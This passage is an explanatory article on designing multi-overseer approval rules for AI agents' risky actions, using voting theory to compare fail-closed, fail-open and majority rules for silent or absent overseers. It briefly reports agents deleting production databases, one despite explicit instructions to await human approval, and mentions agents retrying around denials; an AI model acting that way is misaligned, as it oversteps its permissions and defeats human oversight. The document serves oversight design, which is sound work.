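# Counting silent, late and absent overseers when AI actions need several approvals

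## What a missing overseer is and why the rule must count one

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. Organisations often require a person or a second review system to approve an agent's riskier actions, and they may require several approvals for the riskiest. The usual arrangement is M-of-N approval, in which the organisation names a panel of N overseers and the action runs once M of them have approved it. People sleep, change jobs and miss messages, and review software crashes, so the scheme also needs a rule for an overseer who neither approves nor rejects the action.

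Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computer systems, the requester, asks to delete a production database, which holds the live records that the company's customers depend on. The company asks five overseers and sets the approval threshold at three. By the deadline, two have said yes, one has abstained, two have not answered, and nobody has said no. Does the agent delete the database?

In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval (Nolan, 2025). *AI Agents Under EU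 Law* (2026) lists changes to production databases among the irreversible actions for which checking afterwards may not be enough. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls for approval from several qualified people whenever an action passes a risk threshold.

No counting rule would have saved the Replit database, because the agent skipped the approval. The rule matters only when software holds the action until enough approvals come in, and then it matters every time an overseer fails to reply.

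### Why an overseer may be missing

A program that counts only yeses treats the three gaps in the database case the same way. The gaps can have quite different causes, and the cause determines how much we can infer from a gap about the overseer's judgment of the deletion.

An abstention is a deliberate response. The overseer may lack the expertise, have a conflict of interest, or have doubts that fall short of a no. Abstaining is weak evidence that the request did not persuade them. An overseer who steps aside because the deletion would benefit their own team, for example, tells colleagues nothing about its merits. Approval software may not offer abstention as an option. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for how agents communicate with the programs through which people use them, lets a user accept, decline or cancel when an agent asks a question, where cancelling means dismissing the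 question without choosing. An overseer who abstained after careful thought would probably fall into the same category as one who closed the window without considering the question.

Other overseers receive the request and could answer, but don't. The best numbers on this come from code review, where a programmer invites colleagues to check a change, or patch, before it enters the main body of code. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2018) examined 230,090 patches in four open-source projects. At least one invited reviewer never responded on 16% of patches in LibreOffice, 23% in OpenStack, 47% in Qt and 66% in Android. The share of all invitations that went unanswered ranged from 10% in OpenStack to 41% in Android.

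In the same study, silence had a lot to do with the reviewer and rather less with the patch. A reviewer's past participation rate and experience of writing code were among the strongest predictors of a response. In earlier interviews that Ruangwan and colleagues cite, the main reasons for staying out were time, priorities and interest. For OpenStack, a statistical model that predicted responses using only the reviewer's experience and the patch's characteristics scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the reviewer's habits, workload and ties to the author raised the score to 0.86. It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to a panel voting on a deletion. In the projects studied, a single strong approval could be enough to merge a patch, so a silent reviewer often held nothing up. An overseer who knows that a deadline is running may be more likely to respond.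 Some silence is also an unspoken objection, for example from a junior engineer who dislikes the request but would rather not oppose it in front of a manager.

An unreachable overseer never saw the request, or had no way to send an answer back. The missing answer is no evidence of the overseer's view, but careless software can treat it as a decision. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the design choices in harnesses, the programs that turn a model's replies into actions. In one failure it describes, a harness shuts down with an approval request still open, the process sends "cancel" as it exits, and the harness later reads that as a refusal. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, uses "cancel" both when a browser fails and when a user presses Escape. Under the stricter Agent Client Protocol, which builds on it, a program that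 cannot display a form should return an error, because "decline" and "cancel" both report a user's choice.

Overload makes it harder to tell a silent overseer from an unreachable one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes among its concerns requests for oversight building up faster than people can step in. A request that is four hundredth in an overseer's queue has been delivered but has not effectively reached the overseer.

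A late response does contain a judgment, but it reaches the system after the deadline or after the action has taken effect. A late no to a completed deletion is informative but nearly useless unless somebody can restore a backup. A late yes may rest on facts that have since changed. Under the Agent Client Protocol, an agent should not use a late response to resume work that the user has cancelled. *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that polices agents' actions, handles slow approvals by repeating all the checks on the approved action, in case permissions changed during the wait.

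An overseer may also have stopped being one, as when somebody left the company in March but the list still has five names. This gap is permanent and is not evidence about the deletion or any later request. The removal itself may be suspicious, though, if the requester's manager controls the list and the departed overseer was the most likely to object. If one of the two silent overseers in the database case has left, the real panel has four members, and requiring three approvals out of four is a stricter test than the company meant to set.

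### Three ways to count the gap

A default rule sets how to count abstentions, absences and late responses. Let Y be the number of yes votes, X the number of no votes and U the number of missing responses, so that Y + X + U = N. In the database case, Y = 2, X = 0, U = 3 and the threshold M = 3.

- **Fail-closed** counts missing responses against the action, which runs only if Y ≥ M. Two is less than three, so the database stays.
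- **Fail-open** counts missing responses for the action, which runs if Y + U ≥ M. Two plus three is five, so the agent deletes the database.
- **Respondent majority** ignores everyone who did not vote yes or no. The action runs if Y > X, and two to nothing is a majority, so again the agent deletes the database.

Some fail-open schemes are simpler and let a single objection stop the action. With no objections, the database is deleted under that version too. Voting theory has other rules, but these are enough to show that the same answers from the same five people can lead to the database being deleted or kept, depending on one line in a settings file.

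Leaving out the overseers who didn't answer changes the result only if the number of approvals required falls along with the number of people who respond. With a fixed threshold, it has the same effect as fail-closed, so it isn't a neutral alternative to the first two options. If the rule requires three yes votes and ignores the silent, two yes votes still fall short.

A default can also treat different kinds of missing votes differently. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a system in which automated verifiers vote on an AI planner's changes to a mobile phone network. The system approves a change if every vote received is an approval, rejects it if any vote is a veto, and sends it to a human otherwise, including when there are no votes. It also rejects the change if the evidence package that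 carries the votes misses its deadline. In the database case, the voting part of this rule would ignore the two silent overseers, but the abstention would send the decision to a human because it is a vote that neither approves nor vetoes.

### When nobody has stated a default

Suppose the company never wrote a rule for missing overseers. The deadline still arrives, and the software still does something.

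Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across many machines, provides a clear example. It can consult an outside reviewing program before it accepts a change. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains what happens if the reviewer does not reply within a time limit, which is ten seconds by default. A setting called failurePolicy can be set to Ignore, which lets the change through, or Fail, which rejects it. Administrators can also leave it blank. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* records that blank meant Ignore in the older version of the interface and means Fail in the newer one. An administrator who had never considered the setting therefore switched from fail-open to fail-closed by moving to the new version.

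Having no deadline is also a default. Four of the five harnesses that Joshi tested on this point wait indefinitely for an answer. The action does not run while they wait, so the database is unchanged, as it would be under fail-closed, but an approval the next morning can still release the deletion. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for governing company agents, lets each organisation choose whether the workflow terminates the action or holds it after a timeout.

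Sources disagree about whether an approval request that times out should be denied automatically. Joshi argues that a running harness should never answer a request automatically, even though the agent may stall, because a denial on timeout attributes a refusal to someone who said nothing. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification for agents, recommends denial when an approval request times out. For actions deferred until more context arrives, it makes denial the default and forbids failing open.

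However the software treats a missing overseer, it can at least record truthfully what happened. Kubernetes counts rejections caused by a timeout separately from those the reviewer issued. Joshi wants every refusal to state its source, whether a person, a rule or nobody being present, because a bare "denied" encourages the agent to retry or look for a way round.

### The two errors

A default rule can go wrong by running a harmful action or by blocking a good one.

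If the agent has picked the wrong database and one of the silent overseers would have noticed, fail-open and respondent majority let the agent destroy the customers' records. But if intruders are copying records out of the database and the company already has a clean replacement running, deletion is the right move. Fail-closed then blocks the deletion because two people are asleep, and the leak does more harm every hour.

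Blocking a good action can do serious harm. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a lesson on a training site, reconstructs an example, an outage at the software company Jetstack. A routine repair restarted the machines running an automated reviewer. The reviewer was fail-closed and covered a broad range of changes, so while it was unreachable, Kubernetes rejected every change to the cluster, including the changes needed to bring the reviewer back.

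The errors also reinforce each other. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many approval prompts lead people to approve by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. Joshi reports one case of something similar, in which harmless requests pushed people towards the most permissive mode. A scheme that blocks too much good work may in time be left with overseers who approve everything.

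### Why a different threshold does not answer the question

Lowering the threshold from three to two in the database case would let the deletion run under fail-closed, but the deletion would then also run with two yes votes and three no votes, which is far worse than two yes votes and three gaps. The problem is in the default, which sets what to assume about people who have voted neither yes nor no. A company that tries to fix it by lowering the threshold, which sets how much agreement an action needs, weakens its protection against open objections.

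The default also changes how many of the overseers who vote yes or no must vote yes to meet a given threshold. The numbers below are for a panel of five with a threshold of three.

| Overseers missing | Fail-closed | Fail-open | Respondent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | cannot run | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
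| 4 | cannot run | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The three defaults give the same result when every overseer is present, so the company could run the scheme for months without learning which one it had. When three are missing, as in the database case, fail-closed blocks the deletion however the other two vote, and fail-open runs it even if both vote no.

A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem either. In all four projects that Ruangwan and colleagues studied, patches with more invited reviewers also had more who never responded, as one would expect if each invited reviewer has some chance of not responding. A company that goes from five overseers to nine will collect more yes votes, but it will also have more missing votes to which the default applies.

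## Voting theory: how each majority rule counts abstention and absence

Fail-closed, fail-open and respondent majority all count missing responses together as a single number, U. Parliaments often distinguish members who attend and abstain from members who are absent. Finland's parliament counts an abstention as a no and ignores an absence, while Sweden's ignores both. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) puts rules like these into a common form, so that readers can compare how each rule counts each kind of missing vote.

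### Four responses

A voter in their model can vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay home. On an approval panel, staying home means giving no response by the deadline. As before, Y is the number of yes votes and X the number of no votes. A is the number of abstentions, and H is the number of overseers who stay home. Then Y + X + A + H = N, and U = A + H. The model does not include time, so a late response counts toward H.

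A voting rule is then a list of the combinations of responses that let a proposal pass. Laruelle and Valenciano require that a proposal pass if everyone votes yes and fail if nobody does. They also require that a passing proposal still pass if a voter switches from abstaining or staying home to voting yes, or from voting no to abstaining. They leave open whether staying home is more or less favourable to the proposal than abstaining or voting no, because real rules differ.

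The majority rules below also give every voter the same influence. *Quaternary dichotomous voting rules*, another of their papers, has a wider model in which some voters can have more influence than others. A panel whose security lead can veto any action needs that model.

### Four majorities

If everyone votes yes or no, "more than half" has one meaning. Once somebody abstains or is absent, the meaning depends on whom we count in the total. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) calls the number of people counted the effective population size and sets it separately from the share of them who must agree.

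Legal wording can leave the required number of votes unclear. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, quotes an Alabama judge on a clause in the state constitution that requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill. In a House with 105 seats, the judge wrote, the clause could mean 53 yes votes, or 27 if 53 members are present. On the loosest reading, a vote of ten to five would be enough, even if the other 38 members present didn't vote. A company policy that requires approval from "a majority of the overseers" is ambiguous in the same way.

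Laruelle and Valenciano always count yes and no votes in the total against which a majority is measured. Abstainers and absent voters can each be included or left out, which gives four kinds of majority.

| Rule | The action runs if | Yes | No | Abstain | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Y > ½(Y + X) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of those present | Y > ½(Y + X + A) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
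| Majority of non-abstainers | Y > ½(Y + X + H) | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Absolute majority | Y > ½(Y + X + A + H) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last four columns are weights, which come from moving everything in the formula to one side. For a majority of those present, Y > ½(Y + X + A) becomes Y − X − A > 0. Under each rule, the action runs only if the weights of all the responses add up to more than zero, so a tie blocks it.

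The same method works for larger majorities. If a proposal needs a yes from more than a share q of those the rule counts, each yes has weight 1 − q and everyone else counted has weight −q. At two thirds, a yes has weight ⅓ and a no has weight −⅔, so each no cancels two yeses, as does each abstention or absence that the rule treats as a no.

Majority rules with similar names can treat absence differently. *Liquid Democracy* (2016), a paper on voting with delegation, defines majority as acceptance by most of the non-abstaining voters. This definition compares only yes and no votes, so it matches what Laruelle and Valenciano call simple majority. Their own "majority of non-abstainers" counts people who stay home as noes. Its rationale is that indifferent voters abstain, so a proposal should have the support of most of the others. Laruelle and Valenciano know of no parliament that has used this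 rule.

Simple majority is the easiest of the four rules to satisfy and absolute majority the hardest. An action that wins an absolute majority passes under all four rules, and an action that passes under any of them wins a simple majority. Majority of those present and majority of non-abstainers lie between. Of these two, majority of those present is harder to reach when more overseers abstain than are absent, and easier when more are absent than abstain.

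### Two panels of nine

Suppose a larger company has nine overseers for its agents' riskiest requests. On one request, made during the holidays, four vote yes, two vote no, one abstains and two don't answer. On another, all nine respond, and four vote yes, three vote no and two abstain.

| Rule | Holiday panel: 4 yes, 2 no, 1 abstaining, 2 absent | Full panel: 4 yes, 3 no, 2 abstaining, 0 absent |
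|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 − 2 = 2, runs | 4 − 3 = 1, runs |
| Majority of those present | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, runs | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, blocked |
| Majority of non-abstainers | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, blocked | 4 − 3 = 1, runs |
| Absolute majority | 4 − 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, blocked | 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, blocked |

Both requests have four yes votes. The holiday request passes and the other fails if the rule requires a majority of those present, but the results are reversed if it requires a majority of non-abstainers. A company that wants a moderately strict rule therefore still has to decide whether abstention or absence should count against an action.

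The database case from the opening, with two yes votes, one abstention and two absences, has the same four totals as the holiday panel. The deletion would go ahead under a simple majority or a majority of those present, but not under the other two rules.

An out-of-date list of overseers also matters more under some rules than others. If the two absentees on the holiday panel have left the company, removing their names leaves seven members. Four yes votes are then an absolute majority, so the action runs under all four rules. Simple majority and majority of those present give the same result whether or not the names are removed.

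### How to stay neutral

An overseer who has no view on a request, or who has a conflict of interest, may want to avoid helping either side. A response with a weight of zero in the table of weights helps neither side.

Under simple majority, abstaining and being absent are both neutral. Under a majority of those present, only absence is neutral, because abstaining has the same effect as voting no. Under a majority of non-abstainers, ignoring the request counts against it, so an overseer who wants to stay neutral has to respond and abstain.

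An absolute majority rule counts every overseer as either for or against the action. A yes raises the total, and any other response, including silence, lowers it by the same amount. If eight of the nine overseers have responded and four have said yes, a yes from the ninth runs the action and anything else blocks it. The ninth overseer can't stay neutral, even with no opinion, because doing nothing has the same effect as voting no.

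The weights also show how overseers with a definite view should act. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that a supporter can't do better than vote yes, and an opponent can't do better than vote no. An opponent does equally well by abstaining under a majority of those present, by staying home under a majority of non-abstainers, and by doing either under absolute majority. An overseer never gains by hiding a preference under any of the four rules. Overseers can gain by doing so under some other four-response rules, including simple majority with a participation quorum, according to *Preferences, actions and voting rules* (2012).

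The default therefore affects how we should read silence. Under simple majority, an overseer who objects to a deletion has a good reason to say so, because silence won't help stop it. Under absolute majority, silence has the same effect as a vote against. A company that moves from simple to absolute majority may record fewer objections, even if its overseers disapprove as often as before.

### Ternary games and levels of approval

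The simple voting games that theorists use to measure voting power allow only yes and no votes. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) added abstention as a third option. Every two-option game is a special case of a ternary game, but some ternary games have no two-option equivalent. The paper also extended the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, two standard measures of how often a voter can change the result, to ternary games.

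Allowing abstention changes such measures, as a panel of three overseers shows. Suppose the first two are each equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which gives nine combinations. The third overseer's choice between yes and no decides the result in five of them under simple majority and in four under absolute majority. If abstention is impossible, the two rules are identical and the third overseer decides the result in half of the cases.

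If nobody can stay home, Laruelle and Valenciano's model reduces to a ternary game of this kind. If voters can stay home but can't abstain, the model includes rules that Machover and Felsenthal's framework doesn't cover, because there may be no fixed order between staying home and voting no. If voters can do neither, only yes and no are left, as in Norway's parliament, where members are expected to attend and to vote for or against.

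In *Weighted Voting, Abstention, and Multiple Levels of Approval* (2003), Freixas and Zwicker instead rank the possible responses from most to least favourable to a proposal, so that an opponent should always choose the lowest. All four majorities fit this scheme. Absolute majority has two levels, with yes above everything else, and the others have three. Simple majority puts abstention and absence together in the middle, a majority of those present puts only absence there, and a majority of non-abstainers puts only abstention there. Laruelle and Valenciano dropped the requirement of a single ranking because some parliaments' rules don't have one. In a parliament with a participation quorum, for example, staying home may help or harm a bill depending on who else attends.

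### The rules as defaults for an approval panel

Simple majority is the default rule when only the overseers who respond are counted. It suits a panel where missing responses give no information about the request, but it has no minimum turnout. If one of nine overseers approves and the other eight are asleep, the action runs.

A rule requiring a majority of those present is fail-closed for abstentions, which it counts as noes, and ignores absences. This is arguably reasonable, because an abstention is weak evidence against a request, while silence often has more to do with the overseer than with the request. Vermeule suggests a similar explanation for American states that count abstention on a ballot measure as a no but ignore people who don't go to the polls. Absent voters may not care about the measure, whereas abstainers may be unsure and might oppose it if better informed. Vermeule adds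 that this explanation relies on many contestable assumptions. Counting abstentions as noes can have a large effect. Of 34 constitutional amendments put to Ohio's voters under such a rule between 1851 and 1912, most won a majority of the votes cast on them, but only nine passed.

On an AI approval panel, this default would penalise an honest recusal. An overseer who declares a conflict of interest and abstains in effect votes no, and would influence the result less by ignoring the request.

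A majority of non-abstainers avoids that problem because it ignores abstentions but counts absences against approval. It also guarantees some attendance, since on a panel of nine an action can pass only if at least five overseers vote yes or abstain. Its weakness is that one yes and eight abstentions are enough to authorise an action, even one as serious as deleting a database.

Either of these intermediate defaults works only if the software records abstention separately from silence, which not all approval software does.

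Absolute majority is fail-closed for both abstentions and absences. It is the same as M-of-N approval with a threshold of five on a panel of nine, or three on the five-member panel in the database case. Approval software also allows thresholds of half the panel or less. Laruelle and Valenciano exclude these from their majorities so that two separate groups can't pass contradictory proposals. With a threshold of two out of five, one pair of overseers could approve an agent's request to shut a service down while another pair approved a request to expand it.

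Pure fail-open isn't a voting rule under Laruelle and Valenciano's conditions, which require a proposal with no yes votes to fail. If all nine overseers are silent, a fail-open panel still runs the action. A version that needs at least one yes would qualify. The closest thing to fail-open in their paper is a cap on the number of no votes, which they use only as an addition to a majority. A company that chooses fail-open is asking its overseers for an absence of objection, not for collective approval.

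If everyone must vote yes or no, the number of yes votes needed to accept a proposal also determines the number of no votes needed to reject it. *Liquid Democracy* allows separate quotas for acceptance and rejection when voters can abstain. A panel of nine could require five yes votes to run an action and five no votes to close the request. Neither of the nine-member panels above reaches either number, so both requests would stay open until someone changed their vote or responded late.

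### Vermeule on absolute rules

Vermeule, a legal scholar, argues that absolute rules are better than simple ones under a range of plausible conditions. He first shows how much the choice matters. If 51 members of a 100-member body attend and vote, a simple majority is 26 votes. Requiring two thirds of those voting raises the threshold to 34, while requiring a majority of all members raises it to 51, so changing whom the rule counts makes more difference here than changing the fraction.

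Absolute rules prevent a well-organised minority from winning because its opponents are away. Suppose a 100-member body passes a measure by 26 to 25 that would have lost by 74 to 26 with everyone there. An absolute rule would block it, since 26 votes is short of the 51 required. Requiring two-thirds of the votes cast may not stop absences from deciding the result. If the members are evenly divided and 25 from one side are missing, the other side wins by 50 to 25.

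Something similar could happen on an approval panel without anyone planning it. The requester usually decides when to submit a request. Under simple majority, a request submitted at three in the morning needs fewer approvals than the same request at noon because fewer overseers are voting, while absolute majority requires the same number at any hour.

Jeremy Bentham thought this danger small, because the full majority could return the next day and reverse the decision. Vermeule answers that some decisions are hard to undo in practice, such as publishing information or paying out money. He adds that a surprise decision creates a new status quo, which some members may be reluctant to disturb. If 24 of the 49 absentees in the example dislike the measure but also dislike repealing it, the vote on repeal is 50 to 50 and the measure stands. For AI agents, the strength of Bentham's point depends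 on whether the action can be undone. Overseers can change a setting back the next morning, but they can't restore a database if an agent has deleted the only copy.

Vermeule compares an absolute rule to an insurance policy. It protects the majority against surprise, but the majority must do extra work to assemble enough yes votes whenever it wants to act. That can take a lot of work, because every absence helps a minority that only wants to block things. In a body of 100, for example, a vote of 50 to 20 in favour fails because the rule requires 51 yes votes.

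In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, five of the eight available judges on a federal appeals court voted for the full court to rehear a case. The request failed because five was exactly half of the court's ten judges, not a majority. Florida's supreme court gave a similar reason for choosing a simple majority rule for the state's own appeal courts. It pointed out that if two judges on a court of eight were disqualified and one was ill, an absolute majority rule would require all five of the others to agree.

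At least one federal appeals court partly remedies this by leaving disqualified judges out of the total. An approval panel could do the same for overseers with a conflict of interest. They would then count neither for nor against an action, while the panel would stay fail-closed by counting other absences against it.

Vermeule's most unusual argument for absolute rules is that they let people block a measure without openly opposing it. Members miss votes for many reasons, including illness and other business, so someone pressing them for support can't easily tell whether an absence hides an objection. In 2005, a US Senate motion to end debate on John Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations needed 60 votes and failed 54 to 38, with eight abstentions. Six of the abstainers could have carried it by voting yes. Vermeule conjectures that some of the abstainers opposed Bolton and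 abstained to deflect political pressure.

A junior engineer who doubts a manager's request could use an absolute rule in the same way, and the company might be safer for it. But the rule equally protects an overseer who blocks a necessary repair out of spite or laziness. Vermeule accepts that the tactic can be good or bad and that nobody can tell which from the votes alone. The tactic is probably more harmful on an approval panel than in a legislature, because an engineer who wants to correct a faulty request needs to know what was wrong with it and can't learn that from an overseer's silence.

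The remaining arguments concern politics more than safety. An absolute majority protects minorities much as a two-thirds requirement does, but it is easier to defend in public because it still looks like ordinary majority rule. At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Roger Sherman suggested it for treaties because it would be "less embarrassing". Ease of public defense matters little to a company setting up approvals for its agents. Vermeule also mentions that an absolute majority lets everyone know in advance how many yes votes an action needs, which may be more useful to the company.

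### Dougherty and Edward's comparison

*The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule* (Dougherty and Edward, 2010) uses probability to compare the two rules on five criteria. The Pareto criterion concerns changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. Expected social gain is the average net benefit to the group, and responsiveness is, roughly, how readily the result follows a change in the votes. The fourth criterion comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. The fifth is a modified version of one from the political scientist Douglas Rae, who looked at how often a voter's preference matches the outcome.

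When voters act sincerely, simple majority, with or without a quorum, does better than absolute majority under most conditions on four of the five criteria. The two rules perform much more similarly when voters act strategically.

The likely reason is that strategic voters adjust to how their silence counts. For example, five of nine overseers might favour an action and four oppose it. If one supporter and two opponents don't respond, the vote is four to two. The action passes under simple majority, as most of the panel wants, but fails under absolute majority. If the silent supporter were strategic, they would know that silence counts as a no under absolute majority and would vote yes. The action would then have five votes and pass under both rules.

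Simple majority can produce the opposite mistake. If four overseers are in favour and five against, and two of the opponents stay silent, the action passes by four to three even though most of the panel opposes it. Strategic opponents would see that silence doesn't help them and would vote no, so the action would fail under both rules. The rules disagree less often when more of the overseers who have a preference vote.

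Vermeule criticised an earlier version of this work for assuming sincere voting and for ignoring both the effort of assembling a majority and the political limits on which rules a body can adopt. The published article assumes sincere voting only in parts. Another problem for approval panels is that criteria of this kind measure how well a rule serves the people who vote. If an agent deletes the wrong database, most of the harm falls on customers, who have no vote, so a rule could match the overseers' preferences very well and still expose customers to a serious loss.

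The strategic result also depends on voters' ability to choose whether to respond. An overseer who is asleep, or who never received the notification, can't adjust to the rule. If most absences on a panel are of this kind, the difference between the two rules is likely to stay closer to the one Dougherty and Edward found for sincere voters. Telling overseers that their silence will count as a no may bring in more responses from people who have seen the request, but not from those who are asleep or never received it.

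## Voting theory: when a quorum rewards staying away

Under simple majority, one approval can authorize an action while the other eight overseers are asleep. An obvious fix is a participation quorum, a minimum number of people who must take part for the vote to be valid. Laruelle and Valenciano list the parliaments of Austria, Belgium, Spain and the UK among those that have one. On an approval panel, such a quorum can let an overseer stop an action by staying away rather than voting against it.

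Suppose nine overseers decide by simple majority and at least six must vote. On one request, four vote yes, two vote no and three are absent. The six votes meet the quorum and yes wins, so the action runs. Either opponent could have blocked it by not voting, because yes would still have led four to one but the five votes would have been one short of the quorum.

An approval quorum requires a minimum number of yes votes as well as a majority. If the company sets it at four, the action runs whether the vote is four to two or four to one. The opponent gains nothing by staying away, because a no vote never counts toward the quorum. An approval quorum of five would block the action in both cases.

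The table keeps the four yes votes and varies the number of noes.

| No votes | Overseers voting | Participation quorum of six | Approval quorum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | blocked | runs |
| 1 | 5 | blocked | runs |
| 2 | 6 | runs | runs |
| 3 | 7 | runs | runs |
| 4 | 8 | blocked | blocked |
| 5 | 9 | blocked | blocked |

Under the participation quorum, the action fails if nobody objects and passes if three people do. Under the approval quorum, more opposition can only hurt the action's chances.

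A company that uses a participation quorum also has to say whether abstentions count toward it. If they do, an overseer who abstains because of a conflict of interest could complete the quorum as the sixth participant and let the action through, when ignoring the request would have stopped it.

### The no-show paradox

Voting theorists call it a no-show paradox when a voter gets a better result by staying away than by voting sincerely. Pauly (2013), in *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*, gives an example with five voters and a quorum of three. Two vote for a change, one votes against and two abstain, so the change passes. If the opponent also abstains, turnout falls below the quorum and the change fails.

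Pauly argues against rules like this because they discourage participation and honest voting, make voters guess, perhaps wrongly, how many others will turn out, and leave the organiser unable to interpret an abstention. The last problem may be the worst for an approval panel, since silence was already hard to interpret and now some overseers who oppose an action will stay silent instead of voting no.

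An older form of the paradox arises in elections with several candidates and doesn't need a quorum. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Abstention based on Preference Extensions*, credit Fishburn and Brams with first observing it in 1983. Some voting rules always elect the candidate who would beat every rival head to head, if there is one. Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, no such rule can guarantee that voters are never worse off for taking part. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the threshold from 25 voters to 12 and showed that a rule can meet both conditions with up to 11.

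Moulin's theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote, where simple majority without a quorum has both properties. It would matter to a panel choosing among four ways to repair a system, although a panel of only nine overseers can still avoid the conflict.

Brandl and colleagues argue that strategic abstention is a more serious problem than false voting, because it takes less calculation and because people who think it immoral to misstate their preferences may see nothing wrong with abstaining. An overseer who would never approve a bad request might be comfortable leaving one unanswered.

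### Rules that never reward absence

Pauly proves that approval quorums are the only rules of a certain kind that avoid the paradox by making sincere voting the best choice for supporters and opponents alike, whatever the others do. These rules treat all voters alike, always choose between the change and the status quo, and pass a change that everyone votes for. They pass a change only if it has more yes votes than no votes. If a change has a majority but fails for lack of votes, it must still fail when fewer people vote.

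Ordinary M-of-N approval with a threshold above half the panel is an approval quorum, so it avoids the problem. A lower threshold also needs a majority requirement, or two yes votes could defeat three noes. A company can bring the problem back by adding a minimum turnout. If an action needs five yes votes out of nine and at least six overseers must vote, it runs with five yes votes and one no, but not with five yes votes and four overseers silent. Under this rule, silence is always at least as effective as a no vote, so an opponent never has a reason to vote no.

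Missing the quorum doesn't always mean rejection. Pauly explains that in Dutch local referendums, the city council decides the matter when turnout is too low. An approval panel might escalate the request or leave it open. Supporters then have a reason to stay away too. Suppose the quorum is six, and one overseer has voted yes and four have voted no. A second yes would complete the quorum, and the request would be rejected four to two. If the second supporter stays silent, the request can still be escalated or left open.

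For this three-result case, Pauly shows that the quorum has to apply to whichever side wins. The earlier panel with separate quotas of five for acceptance and rejection meets this condition.

### What silent overseers would have chosen

Even if nobody stays away on purpose, the company doesn't know what the absent overseers think. In *The voter who wasn't there*, Côrte-Real and Pereira (2004) prove that once abstention is possible, no rule for a yes-or-no vote can guarantee a result that represents everyone entitled to vote, unless we restrict what abstainers might want.

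On the nine-member panel, four overseers have voted yes, two have voted no and three are silent. If all three silent overseers are opposed, the panel rejects the action by five to four, and if all three are in favour, it approves by seven to two. The recorded counts are the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

Each default amounts to an assumption about what those three people think. Absolute majority gives the right answer if they are opposed, fail-open if they are in favour, and simple majority if they are indifferent or their votes wouldn't have changed the result. A participation quorum of six is harder to defend this way, because it blocks an action with five yes votes and four absences, even though five is a majority of the panel whatever the other four think.

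Côrte-Real and Pereira recommend deliberately choosing an interpretation of abstention and then deriving the voting rule from it. For an approval panel, this means finding out why overseers don't respond. The company has little reason to read silence as opposition if it mostly reflects workload and habit, as in the code review projects, but good reason if junior staff go quiet when they disagree with a manager. The right interpretation could differ between two panels in the same company.

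Most results about voting rules assume that everyone affected votes. In *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, Meir (2025) argues that theorists should treat partial participation as the normal case and check almost all of these results for robustness to abstention. The paper reports turnout of 73% in votes at US companies, 53% in Israel's parliament and 1% to 14% in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Meir expects full turnout only in small votes with high stakes, such as juries and papal elections. An approval panel is also small and may face high stakes, but its members, unlike jurors and cardinals, have to fit votes around other work several times a week.

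A result passes one of Meir's tests if it would hold even if every absent member had voted for the losing side, so the winning side's lead must be larger than the number of people absent. A vote of four to two with three absent fails, while five to two with two absent passes. A yes result passes only if it has an absolute majority of the whole panel. Requiring an absolute majority is therefore a natural choice for a company that won't run an action based on a guess about how silent overseers would have voted, though it can still block an action that most of the panel would have approved.

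The most favourable case is random absence. Meir notes that in a population of a million where 60% prefer one option, the other option has a negligible chance of winning even if only half the population votes. Nine people are too few for this averaging to work well. If five of the nine oppose an action and three are absent at random, the action still runs under simple majority for 10 of the 84 possible sets of absentees, or 12%. If five are in favour, it runs for 34 of the 84, or 40%, largely because six voters often tie.

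Higher turnout therefore helps even when absences are random. Meir and Ganesh Ghalme have proposed a second round of voting when the first is nearly tied, since people are more likely to vote if they think their vote will matter. An approval panel could similarly extend the deadline and contact the silent overseers only when their answers could change the result.

A model could also predict how an absent overseer would have voted. Meir thinks learned preferences might suit tuning a recommendation system, but is wary of using them wherever participation has value in itself. Human approval of an AI agent's actions is surely such a case, because a predicted vote adds no human scrutiny.

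### Maniquet and Morelli's argument for approval quorums

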